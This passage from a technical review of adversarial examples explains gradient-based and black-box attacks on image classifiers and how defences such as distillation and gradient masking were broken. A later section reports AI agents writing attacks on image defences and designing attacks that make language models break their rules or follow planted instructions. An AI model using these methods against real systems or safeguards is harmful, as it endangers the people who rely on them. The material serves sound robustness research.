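The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so the pixel always lies between 0 and 1, and the optimiser can set $w_i$ to any number. A $w_i$ of 0 gives a pixel of 0.5, and a $w_i$ of 2 gives 0.98. The finished image still has to be rounded to whole grey levels, which can undo such a small perturbation. When that happened, the attack repaired the image by adjusting one pixel at a time.

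The attacker still has to choose $c$. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded when $c$ was below 0.1. Above 1 it always succeeded, but with larger perturbations than necessary. Carlini and Wagner used binary search, which repeatedly halves the range of candidates, to look for the smallest $c$ that worked. In their comparison of objectives, they tried 20 values of $c$ for each image and took 10,000 steps with each value, so one adversarial example could require 200,000 gradients, while the fast gradient sign method requires one. Even so, no attack took more than a few minutes per image.

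Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack runs their L2 attack repeatedly. After each run, it finds the changed pixel that contributes least and fixes it at its original value, stopping when the L2 attack fails. L-infinity needed a different approach because that norm depends only on the largest change. Gradient descent would reduce one pixel's change while another's grew, then do the reverse. Carlini and Wagner instead penalised every change above a threshold, and lowered the threshold by 10% each time all the changes were below it.

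### The choice of objective

Carlini and Wagner compared seven versions of $h$ on 1,000 attacks and found a threefold difference in quality between the best and the worst. They say the worst was cross-entropy, the loss that earlier work had mostly used, but it does better than that in their published averages. With random targets on MNIST and the tanh variable, it needed an average L2 change of 4.35, compared with 3.47 for the logit margin, and both succeeded every time. An objective that pushed the target's probability up to one half did much worse, succeeding only 55% of the time. Even for the easiest target classes, its successful attacks needed an average change of 5.01, compared with 1.94 for the logit margin.

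Their explanation fits that probability objective best. Along a straight line from the original image to the adversarial one, the target's logit rises almost steadily, but its probability follows an S-shaped curve, nearly flat at first and then steep. On the flat part, $c$ has to be enormous to move the image at all, about a million on average for this objective. On the steep part, the same $c$ makes the distance term irrelevant, so the search moves toward the target without keeping the perturbation small. The slope of the logit margin changes little, so one value of $c$ works throughout.

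### Defensive distillation, or how an attack can fail

A poor objective can also make an attack fail on a network that has many adversarial examples. Defensive distillation, which Papernot and colleagues proposed in 2016, is the standard example. It reduced the success rate of existing attacks from about 95% to 0.5%.

The defence trains two networks with the same architecture. In both, the softmax divides every logit by a constant $T$, called the temperature, before computing probabilities. The first network learns from the ordinary labels. The second learns from the first network's probabilities, for example "80% seven, 20% one". When the second network goes into use, its owner sets $T$ back to 1. Training on these softer labels was meant to remove the blind spots where adversarial examples were thought to lie.

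Distillation made the logits larger. A network that trains with its logits divided by 100 learns to produce logits about 100 times as large, and they stay large when the division stops. Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of the logits summed to an average of 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at a temperature of 100.

Multiplying every logit by 100 changes none of a classifier's answers, because the highest logit is still the highest. Every adversarial example that fooled the network before would still fool it. But the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

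$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\, \nabla_x z_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of class $i$. With the cat's logits at 200, 100 and 0, the dog's probability is about $4 \times 10^{-44}$, and a computer working with 32-bit numbers rounds the cat's probability to exactly 1. The first term vanishes and the others are too small to matter. The attack receives a gradient of zero, as if no pixel had any effect on the answer, and stops where it started.

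The Carlini-Wagner attack uses logits, the network's outputs before softmax, and it found adversarial examples for 100% of the images on distilled networks. With random targets, the average L2 change rose from 1.76 on an ordinary network to 2.2 on a distilled one for MNIST, and from 0.33 to 0.60 for CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation added almost no value. That seems fair for MNIST, where they found no relation between temperature and distance. The CIFAR-10 distance nearly doubled, so the defence may have helped slightly there, though far less than the 0.5% attack success rate had suggested.

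Carlini and Wagner also broke defensive distillation without using the distilled network's gradients. They made adversarial examples on an ordinary network with the confidence parameter $\kappa$ set to 40, and these fooled the distilled network almost every time. Dividing the distilled network's logits by the temperature $T$ again made the older L-BFGS attack work, but not the fast gradient sign method, and they say they can't explain why.

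### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a defence deprives the attacker of useful gradients but leaves the adversarial examples in place. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference whose designers claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on gradient masking that resulted directly from their design. The researchers sorted the causes of this masking into three groups and found a way round each.

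Some defences include a step with no useful gradient. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to one of 16 grey levels before classifying the image. A tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change the rounded value, so the gradient is zero. Athalye and colleagues still run the image through the rounding, but compute the gradient as if the rounding weren't there, a method they call backward pass differentiable approximation. This works because the rounded image is close to the original, so a direction that raises the loss for one tends to raise it for the other. The gradient is slightly wrong each time, so the attack may need more iterations. Only the gradient calculation should skip the defence's step. When they also removed it from the forward calculation, the attack became much weaker or stopped working.

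Other defences add randomness, for example by resizing each image by a random amount. A gradient computed for one random draw may be useless for the next, so the attacker averages the gradient over many draws. A third group runs the image through a long loop of calculations, and the gradient vanishes or explodes as it passes back through the loop. To skip the loop, the attacker looks for a new variable that produces only images the loop would leave unchanged.

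With these methods, Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy of six of the seven defences to between 0% and 9%, and that of the seventh to 55%. If a defence also included training on adversarial examples, its figure is for the defence without that training. The two defences that did not rely on masking trained on adversarial examples and kept accuracies of 47% and 15%.

They also list symptoms that should make a researcher suspect masking, though the list may not catch every case. One large step might work better than many small ones, or an attack without gradients might beat one that uses them. If random guessing finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack missed, the gradients are probably misleading. Allowing larger perturbations should produce more successes. An attack with no limit on the perturbation should always succeed, since it could replace the picture altogether, so a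 failure there means the attack is faulty.

### Adaptive attacks

All of these repairs depend on knowing how the defence works. An attack designed for a particular defence, with full knowledge of it, is called an adaptive attack. By 2020 researchers generally expected a paper proposing a defence to include one, but the attempts were often half-hearted. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen published defences whose designers had tried to test them adaptively. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and they concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

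Designers have a conflict of interest when they test their own defence, although weak tests can also result from a lack of skill or time. An attack needs only one weakness to succeed, but someone who has spent months on a defence may stop after the first few attacks fail. In their 2019 guidelines, Carlini, Athalye and others advise designers to try several kinds of attack and to check that each has converged, meaning that more steps would not make it stronger.

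### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that even researchers who tried to follow the guidelines could get the evaluation wrong. To address this, they proposed AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to choose. They meant it as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

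Two of the four are versions of PGD that set their own step length. Each begins with steps of twice the budget, to explore widely, and stops at intervals to check progress. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step and resumes from the best image so far. One version uses cross-entropy. The other uses a new objective, the difference of logits ratio:

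$$\text{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest logits. For the cat photograph it is −(2 − 1)/(2 − 0) = −0.5. Multiply all the logits by 100 and it is still −0.5, so the trick that defeated earlier attacks on distilled networks has no effect. AutoAttack uses a targeted form of this objective and tries nine wrong classes in turn.

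The objective mattered more than the step length. Across 43 defended networks, average robust accuracy was 54.84% under the best fixed-step version of PGD with cross-entropy. Setting the step length automatically reduced this to 54.00%, and also changing the objective reduced it to 48.53%.

The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses the boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes without using gradients and keeps those that help. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. The table gives Croce and Hein's results for four CIFAR-10 networks, one by Mądry and colleagues and three from papers by Atzmon, Pang, Xiao and their colleagues. The budget is 8/255 or very close to it, and the figures are percentages of images classified correctly.

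| Network | Unaltered | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, logits ratio | FAB | Square | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Atzmon | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
| Pang | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |
| Xiao | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |

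On Mądry's network, all three gradient attacks give similar results. An attack with a different objective fooled Pang's network on every image, although testing with cross-entropy alone would have made it seem almost immune. Large logits made the gradients of Atzmon's network zero for nearly every pixel until Croce and Hein divided the logits by a constant, after which ordinary PGD worked much better. Xiao's network shows one symptom of gradient masking, since the gradient-free attack did best and FAB found no adversarial examples.

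Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks that had no random component. It found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported for all but one network, where its figure was 0.03 percentage points higher. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight.

AutoAttack is still in common use. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) uses it to measure robustness at several L-infinity budgets, and attributes its popularity to its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and variety of attacks. But because its settings are fixed, AutoAttack can't adapt to a defence. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) broke existing adaptive attacks into reusable parts and had a program search for the combination that worked best on each defence. On 10 of 24 defences, the search found between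 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, and on the other 14 it did about as well or better.

### Testing at more than one budget

Researchers usually run AutoAttack at a single perturbation budget. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) object to this in *Adversarial Frontiers* and prefer to plot robust accuracy against every budget, because the curves for two defences can cross. When they changed the budget from the usual one, nearly all the defences they ranked changed position. On CIFAR-10 with L2 budgets, 17 defences moved by at least five places.

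To draw the curve, they use attacks that search for the smallest perturbation, because one run covers every perturbation budget. They ran a large pool of these attacks on each network and recorded the smallest distance any attack found for each image, which they call the attack frontier. Since running the whole pool takes a lot of compute, they chose a few attacks, and a number of steps for each, that came as close to the frontier as possible for a given amount of compute. Some attacks were worth running for only 100 or 200 passes through the network instead of the full 1,000.

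They tested these combinations on 13 defences that they had not used to choose the combinations. With L2 budgets, the combinations matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of the 13 with 4,000 passes per image, while AutoAttack used up to 7,566. With L-infinity budgets, the combinations matched or beat it on at most 10. However, if a defence masks its gradients in a way that defeats every attack in the pool, the frontier will be too high at every budget, and that defence will still need an attack written for it.

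### Language models that write attacks

In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could do that job. They collected 51 original, often messy implementations of published image defences and added 24 that two researchers had rewritten as teaching exercises. A model had to produce 1,000 altered images within a fixed budget, and a defence counted as broken if its accuracy fell to less than half its original level.

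Each model had tools for running code and a task split into the steps a human expert would take. The model first had to get the defence running, then make it differentiable so that gradients existed, then try the fast gradient sign method to check that the gradients were useful, and finally extend the attack to PGD. Of the 51 real defences, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 running, made 22 differentiable, got one-step attacks working on 13 and broke 11. Some of the failures were familiar. In one case the model made up a gradient for a step that had none, using the sum of the pixels, which gave the attack no useful direction. When a defence masked its gradients, the model never found the right fix. Other failures had nothing to do with adversarial examples. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the models kept calling functions that version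 didn't have.

In the conference version of the same paper, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences, and that several agents together broke 37% of the real defences and 87% of the exercises. These figures are for 2025 models, so they probably understate what current models can do. The claim that adaptive attacks can't be automated already looks too strong, although the agents didn't break most of the real defences in this test.

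Automated attacks have had a more mixed record against language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) observes that simple algorithms such as PGD break image defences far more reliably than any person could by hand, whereas human experts still find ways past language models' defences after automated attacks have failed. *Claudini* (2026) used AI agents to design new attack algorithms. The agents started with existing attacks and their scores, then repeatedly proposed, coded and tested new ones within a fixed computing budget. The resulting white-box attacks outperformed more than 30 existing methods at getting language models to break their rules or follow planted instructions. *Claudini* argues that anyone who proposes a defence should now have to test it, at a minimum, against agents like these.

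## Untargeted and targeted goals

PGD as described above is untargeted, and the Carlini-Wagner attack is targeted. Most gradient attacks can work for either goal after a small change to the objective.

### The change of sign

Let $t$ be the class the attacker wants. For a fixed budget, the two problems are

$$\text{untargeted: } \max_{\|r\| \le \epsilon} L(f(x+r), y) \qquad\qquad \text{targeted: } \min_{\|r\| \le \epsilon} L(f(x+r), t)$$

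*Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) gives one step of an untargeted attack and one step of a targeted attack for an L-infinity budget. The untargeted step adds $\alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x), y))$ to the image, where $y$ is the correct class. The targeted step subtracts $\alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x), t))$, where $t$ is the target class. Both the sign and the class in the loss have to change, because flipping only the sign would raise the network's confidence in the correct class.

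The earlier cat photograph, with probabilities of 66.5% (cat), 24.5% (dog) and 9.0% (fox), shows how the two objectives differ. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to a class's logit is that class's probability, minus 1 if it is the class used as the label in the loss. The table gives the resulting push on each logit.

| Class | Untargeted | Targeted at "fox" |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | −0.335 | −0.665 |
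| Dog | +0.245 | −0.245 |
| Fox | +0.090 | +0.910 |

The untargeted attack pushes the dog up almost three times as hard as the fox, because the dog is already the more probable of the two. The targeted attack pushes the dog down, since a dog in the lead would be a failure. (The attacker can change only pixels, so how far each logit really moves depends on the network.)

When the attacker wants the smallest perturbation $r$, the untargeted condition is $f(x+r) \neq y$ and the targeted one is $f(x+r) = t$. Carlini and Wagner note that an untargeted attack is equivalent to running a targeted attack on every wrong class and keeping the closest result, although an attack designed for the untargeted goal is faster and often less accurate. The smallest untargeted perturbation can therefore never be larger than the smallest targeted one.

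A vision-language model answers questions about pictures in words rather than choosing from a fixed set of classes. It first converts the picture into a list of numbers called an embedding, and Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) attack this step in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*. Their targeted attack minimises the distance between the altered picture's embedding and that of a chosen target picture, while their untargeted attack maximises the distance from the original's embedding. Because this distance and its gradient are both zero at the original picture, they add a little random noise before starting the untargeted search.

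### Lowering confidence, and turning one class into another

*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) lists four goals instead of two. It adds the goal of reducing the model's confidence without changing its answer, and it splits the targeted goal in two. In targeted misclassification, the attacker can submit any input that gets the chosen label, including speckles that don't look like anything. In source/target misclassification, the attacker has to make the model assign a particular input, such as an image of a 0, to a particular class, such as 6. The fooling images of Nguyen and colleagues are examples of targeted misclassification. Most papers on adversarial examples start from a real picture and call source/target misclassification "targeted".

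Researchers were slow to take up confidence reduction. Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, a survey, noted that the literature had not explored it. Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, later did so in detail. If $k$ is the class the model predicts for the original, their underconfidence attack solves

$$\min_r \; p_k(x+r) - \max_{j \neq k} p_j(x+r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = k, \;\; \|r\| \le \epsilon$$

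For the cat photograph, the attacker tries to shrink the difference from 42 percentage points to almost nothing while keeping "cat" as the top label. An overconfidence attack minimises $1 - p_k$ under the same constraints. Neither attack produces an adversarial example as defined here, since the label doesn't change. Both could still do harm where a system acts on confidence, for instance by sending low-confidence cases to a person. An attacker could overload the reviewers with correct answers that have low confidence, or raise the confidence of a wrong answer enough to skip review.

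### Distances in a linear classifier

For a linear classifier, it is possible to calculate exactly how much further away a chosen class is than the nearest one. Each class $k$ has a weight vector $w_k$, which lists how much its logit rises when each input value increases by 1. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, give the L2 distance from an input to the boundary between its own class $y$ and another class $k$:

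$$d_k = \frac{z_y - z_k}{\|w_y - w_k\|_2}$$

The numerator is the gap between the logits, and the denominator is the fastest rate at which moving the input can close that gap.

Suppose classes A, B and C have logits of 2, 1 and −1, and the weight vectors of any two classes differ by a vector of length 2. The boundary with B is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5 away, and the boundary with C is (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5 away. An untargeted attacker needs a perturbation only slightly longer than 0.5. A targeted attacker who wants C needs a little more than 1.5, because reaching the boundary between A and C doesn't put C ahead of B.

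An input of just two numbers is enough to check this. Let the attacker change them by $r_1$ and $r_2$, and let the logits be

$$z_A = 2, \qquad z_B = 1 + 2r_1, \qquad z_C = -1 + r_1 + \sqrt{3}\,r_2$$

| Change $(r_1, r_2)$ | L2 length | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | −0.5 |
| (0.75, 1.30) | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 2 |
| (0.5, 1.44) | 1.53 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

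At a distance of 1.5, C's logit equals A's, but B's is higher, so the classifier outputs B. The shortest route to C goes through the point where all three logits are equal, at a distance of $\sqrt{7/3}$, or about 1.53, and any small step beyond that point in C's favour succeeds. This is why the Carlini-Wagner objective compares the target's logit with the highest of the other logits, not just with that of the correct class.

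The class with the second-highest logit isn't always the nearest. If the weight vectors of A and B differed by only 0.5, B would be at a distance of 2, and C would be closer despite its lower logit. Neural networks aren't linear, so DeepFool, an untargeted attack, approximates the network as linear around the current image, uses this formula to step to the nearest boundary, and repeats until the label changes.

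### The cost of a target on ImageNet

Carlini and Wagner measured the difference on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that Inception v3 classified correctly. The first three rows of the table show average perturbation sizes for their own attacks, which always succeeded. The last two rows show success rates for older attacks, which could change the image by any amount.

| Attack and measure | Untargeted | Random target | Least likely target |
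|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, L2 distance | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |
| Carlini-Wagner, pixels changed | 48 | 410 | 5,200 |
| Carlini-Wagner, largest change | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.01 |
| Single gradient step, success | 100% | 2% | 0% |
| Many small steps, success | 100% | 99% | 98% |

The least likely target requires a larger perturbation than an untargeted error, and how much larger depends heavily on the norm. It took about 108 times as many pixels, but only seven times the L2 distance and two and a half times the largest change to any pixel. Even so, the 5,200 pixels are only about 6% of the picture, and the largest change, 0.01, is less than three grey levels. The difference between norms is plausibly because an L-infinity attack can use every pixel from the start, so slightly larger changes to each add up to a large total change, while an L0 attack has to change additional pixels, each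 probably less useful than the last.

The column headings "untargeted" and "least likely" may be slightly misleading, because the text describes approximating the easiest and hardest cases with 100 randomly chosen target classes per image. If the outer columns come from that procedure, the true untargeted distance could be smaller than 0.32 and the hardest larger than 2.22. The results are also for an undefended network from 2016 or earlier, so they are better evidence for the order of difficulty than for how large a perturbation a current model would need.

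### Choosing the target class

A success rate for targeted attacks means little unless the researchers say how they chose the targets. Carlini and Wagner use three rules. The best case, from the attacker's point of view, attacks every wrong class and reports the easiest. The average case picks a wrong class at random, and the worst case attacks every wrong class and reports the hardest. The mean L2 distances for these cases were 1.36, 1.76 and 2.60 on MNIST, and 0.17, 0.33 and 0.51 on CIFAR-10. The hardest of the nine wrong classes was about twice as far away as the easiest on MNIST and three times as far on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, with 999 wrong classes, the ratio was about seven.

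The best case can also make an attack look stronger than it is. Carlini and Wagner note that if a classifier is right on only 80% of images, the best-case attack needs no change on the other 20%. They therefore restricted the ImageNet test to images that the network already classified correctly.

Kurakin and colleagues always aim at the class to which the network gives the lowest probability on the original image. This takes much less computation than trying every class, but the least likely class isn't necessarily the hardest to reach, because the distance in the linear formula depends on the weight vectors as well as on the gap in logits.

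Averages over random targets can hide large differences between classes. Papernot and colleagues tried to turn 30,000 MNIST digits into each of the nine other digits by making pixels fully white. Changing at most 14.5% of the pixels, they succeeded 97.1% of the time, and a successful attack changed 32 of the 784 pixels on average. They could turn almost any digit into a 0, 8 or 9, but 1 and 7 were very hard targets. This is probably partly because the attack could add strokes but not remove them, and adding strokes to a 0 doesn't make it look more like a 1. The digits 0, 2 and 8 were hard to change into any other digit. Harder pairs took more pixel changes to leave the original class, but about as many as other pairs to reach the target after that.

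The attack also affects which source-target pairs are hard. Papernot and colleagues found 7s easy to turn into other digits, but in Carlini and Wagner's examples, which used one image of each digit, turning a 7 into a 6 seemed to require the most visible change.

*One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) reports even larger gaps on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. Images made by attacking a different model got a ResNet, a common type of image network, to output the target class 95.3% of the time when the target was "bicycle" but only 14.6% when it was "road". The paper attributes this to the network recognising some classes by features such as colour, which a small perturbation can't easily imitate. But the same attack got a vision transformer, which has a different design, to output "road" 93.1% of the time, so the difficulty depends on the network as well as the class.

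### Newer models

The gap between targeted and untargeted goals is still wide on recent models. Zini and colleagues attacked four open vision-language models, using 1,000 ImageNet pictures and pairing each with a random target picture, so a targeted attack might have to make a model describe a dog in a meadow as a bedside lamp. A separate language model judged the results. A targeted attack succeeded if the new description matched the target, and an untargeted attack succeeded if the new description differed in meaning from the original. The table shows the success rates at L-infinity budgets of 0.05 (about 13 grey levels) and 0.20 (about 51).

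| Model | Untargeted, 0.05 | Untargeted, 0.20 | Targeted, 0.05 | Targeted, 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 93.7% | 97.5% | 9.2% | 25.0% |
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 99.8% | 99.8% | 41.2% | 45.9% |
| FastVLM-7B | 99.8% | 99.4% | 26.4% | 29.5% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 93.0% | 97.1% | 2.0% | 1.6% |

Part of the gap comes from the scoring, because an untargeted attack can succeed with many different sentences, while a targeted attack has to match one. Zini and colleagues call Phi-3.5-Vision "highly robust" to the targeted attack, which seems too generous. Quadrupling the budget should have helped the attacker. Since it didn't, the search was probably getting stuck, and a stronger targeted attack might do much better. The 2% success rate alone would also make the model look nearly immune, yet the untargeted attack succeeded on 93% of pictures within the same budget. Resisting untargeted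 attacks is therefore stronger evidence for a defence, since any error counts against it, and hitting a chosen target is stronger evidence for an attack.

Targeted attacks are also harder when the attacker sees only the model's label. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) compares such attacks on Inception-v4. After 10,000 queries, the established HopSkipJumpAttack reached an average L2 distance of 11.65 for untargeted errors and 32.95 for targeted ones. After 20,000 queries, the targeted distance was still 19.52. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) also found targeted attacks harder in digital tests on traffic-sign classifiers.

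### When there are only two classes

The two goals coincide when there is only one wrong class. If a file must be either malicious or harmless, any error on a malicious file makes it "harmless". The calculations coincide too. With two classes, the gradient that raises the loss on $y$ and the one that lowers the loss on $t$ are

$$\nabla_x L_y = -p_t\,\nabla_x(z_y - z_t), \qquad -\nabla_x L_t = -p_y\,\nabla_x(z_y - z_t)$$

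When a classifier has only two classes, the gradient steps for the untargeted and targeted goals point in the same direction and differ only in length, so a step that uses only the sign of the gradient is identical for both goals.

The direction of the error matters to a malware author, who wants malicious files to pass as harmless and gains nothing when a harmless file sets off an alarm. In Papernot and colleagues' terms, this attacker has both a source class (malicious) and a target class (harmless). Robust accuracy averaged over all files would mix missed malware with false alarms, which help only an attacker trying to discredit the detector or make it unusable.

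### Errors that may not matter

When a classifier has many classes, an untargeted attack can succeed without doing much harm. Untargeted attacks on ImageNet kept producing what Kurakin and colleagues called uninteresting mistakes, such as confusing one breed of sled dog with another, so they began targeting the least likely class.

Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, measured how common such mistakes are. They started with 19,025 photographs that seven networks all classified correctly, and aimed each attack at making one network assign a chosen class. They then tested the altered photographs on the other networks and counted any wrong answer as a success. In 71% of the 289,244 successes, the wrong answer was among the five classes that the fooled network had ranked most likely for the unaltered photograph. Of the adversarial examples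 made from photographs of dogs and other canines, 84.6% were classified as another canine.

ImageNet makes this outcome more likely, because 130 of its 1,000 classes are canines. Cats and their relatives have only 13 classes, and for them the share was 51.3%, still far above chance. The bias fits the gradients in the cat example, where the untargeted objective pushed hardest towards the runner-up.

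Ozbulak and colleagues ask whether mistaking one brown dog for another should count as much as misreading a road sign. A success rate that counts them equally probably overstates the danger for a system that only has to detect whether a picture contains a dog. But classes that look alike can have very different consequences. Speed-limit signs for 30 and 80 differ by one digit, and an untargeted attack that made a model read one as the other could do harm.

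### What different attackers need

A saboteur may be content with any error. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* calls its untargeted scenario "service disruption". An attacker who wants a car to miss a stop sign doesn't much care how the car classifies the sign instead, but one who wants the car to drive at a particular speed has to make it classify the sign as a particular one.

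In face recognition, researchers call the untargeted goal dodging and the targeted goal impersonation. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) gives the examples of a person avoiding surveillance, who only needs the system to identify them as someone else, and a person unlocking a stolen phone, who has to pass as its owner. Vassilev and colleagues describe printed eyeglass frames that researchers designed for either purpose. They also report that in the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks with masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people to claim unemployment benefits. This fraud is targeted because the face has to match a particular identity.

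For an ordinary classifier, every targeted success is also an untargeted success, because the model gives only one label. *Rethinking Impersonation and Dodging Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) explains that this isn't true of face recognition systems. These systems compare the embeddings of two photographs and declare a match if the distance between them is below a threshold, so one photograph can match two people. With a threshold of 1, an altered photograph at a distance of 0.9 from the victim and 0.8 from the attacker matches both. The attacker gets in as the victim, but an investigator could still identify the attacker.

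Zhou and colleagues found that when attackers had no access to the system they were attacking, most photographs that succeeded at impersonation (matching another person) failed at dodging (no longer matching the attacker). Adding the two objectives together worked poorly because improving one tended to weaken the other. Their own method first makes an impersonating photograph, then removes the smallest changes from the perturbation and uses the freed pixels to move the photograph away from the attacker's own identity.

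## Black-box attacks: transfer and queries

PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack need the network's weights, which companies that sell access to a model usually keep private. Without the weights, an attacker's options depend on what the model returns.

An image-labelling service that receives the cat photograph might return the probability of every class (66.5% cat, 24.5% dog, 9.0% fox) or just the label "cat". An attacker may also get no reply, like a person who walks past a surveillance camera and never learns whether it recognised them. Probabilities help the attacker most. If brightening one pixel lowers the cat's probability from 66.5% to 66.4%, the attacker knows to brighten it further. An attacker who sees only the label would still see "cat", and would learn nothing useful about that pixel unless the photograph was already close to the boundary with another class. Vassilev and colleagues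 call attacks that use probabilities or logits score-based, and attacks that use only labels decision-based.

### Transfer between models

An attacker who gets no replies from the target model can run a white-box attack on a different model, called a substitute or surrogate, and send the result to the target. This can work because adversarial examples often transfer, that is, they fool models other than the one used to make them. *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2019) uses the term "one-shot" for transfer without feedback, where the attacker cannot correct a failed example.

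Szegedy and colleagues measured transfer on MNIST. They split the 60,000 training images into halves and trained small networks A and B on one half and small network C on the other. A and C had the same architecture, while B had larger layers. They made the smallest perturbations they could find for each network and tested all three networks on the altered test digits. They repeated the test with perturbations scaled up from a standard deviation of about 0.06 to 0.1. The table shows how many altered digits each network misclassified.

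| Altered digits | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made on A, smallest change | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Made on B, smallest change | 6.3% | 100% | 5.1% |
| Made on C, smallest change | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| Made on A, scaled up | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Made on B, scaled up | 96% | 100% | 22% |
| Made on C, scaled up | 27% | 50% | 100% |
| Random noise, 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

Compared with the networks' error rate of about 2% on unaltered digits, the smallest perturbations barely transferred between networks trained on different halves of the data. Larger ones transferred much better. A smallest perturbation stops just past the boundary of the network under attack, and another network's boundary may lie slightly further out. An attacker who relies on transfer should therefore use the whole perturbation budget. Sharing training data seems to have mattered more than sharing an architecture,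 since the scaled-up digits made on A fooled B far more often than they fooled C, though three networks are too few to be sure.

Szegedy and colleagues also tested six classifiers trained on the full training set, and transfer between them ranged from 2% to 87%. Some of these figures overstate transfer. For example, a heavily regularised linear classifier misclassified 21.1% of the digits altered to fool one of the neural networks, but it already misclassified 21.2% of unaltered digits. Digits altered to fool that linear classifier also fooled two neural networks nearly half the time. Those perturbations were more than twice as large as the ones made on the networks themselves, but size alone doesn't explain the errors, because random noise twice as large as those perturbations caused errors on only 4% to 5% of digits.

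How often an attack transfers still depends on the pair of models. *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (2026) made adversarial images on one version of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. The images made another version of CLIP pick the wrong caption 83.52% of the time, but did so only 32.01% of the time on ALBEF, a different model for the same task. A shared architecture can't explain the higher rate, because one CLIP version is a transformer and the other is a convolutional network.

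### Training a substitute

If no suitable model is available, an attacker who can send queries can train one to imitate the target. Papernot and colleagues introduced the best-known method in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016):

1. Collect a small set of inputs of the right kind, such as a few handwritten digits.
2. Send them to the target and record the label it returns for each.
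3. Train the substitute on these inputs and labels.
4. For each input $x$ with label $k$, compute the gradient of the substitute's output for class $k$, and add a new input $x + \lambda \cdot \text{sign}(\text{gradient})$ to the set, where $\lambda$ is a small step.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the enlarged set.

The new inputs lie in the directions in which the substitute's output changes fastest, so the target's labels for them help to show where its boundaries are. Every input produces one new input, which doubles the set in each round. Starting from 100 digits, six rounds give 6,400, at a cost of one query each. (Vassilev and colleagues describe these queries as score-based, but the method needs only labels.)

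The attacker never computes the target's gradients, so the method can work on models that have none. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, lists decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers among the models it has fooled. For the same reason, a defence that only hides the target's gradients gives little protection.

Papernot and colleagues tested the method on models hosted by MetaMind, Amazon and Google, which misclassified 84.24%, 96.19% and 88.94% of the adversarial examples, respectively. The researchers had created these models through their own accounts to recognise MNIST digits, so they weren't attacking the companies' own products. The tests still show that an attacker can succeed without knowing what kind of model is behind the interface.

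*Stochastic Substitute Training* (2018) tested a grey-box alternative to this method on three versions of a defence that randomly blanks out parts of the input. With the same distortion, the alternative succeeded 2 to 3.4 times as often as the original method.

### Ensembles and targeted transfer

An example made on one substitute may exploit a peculiarity that the target doesn't share. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016), Liu and colleagues tried to avoid this by attacking several networks at once. For a target class $t$, they solve

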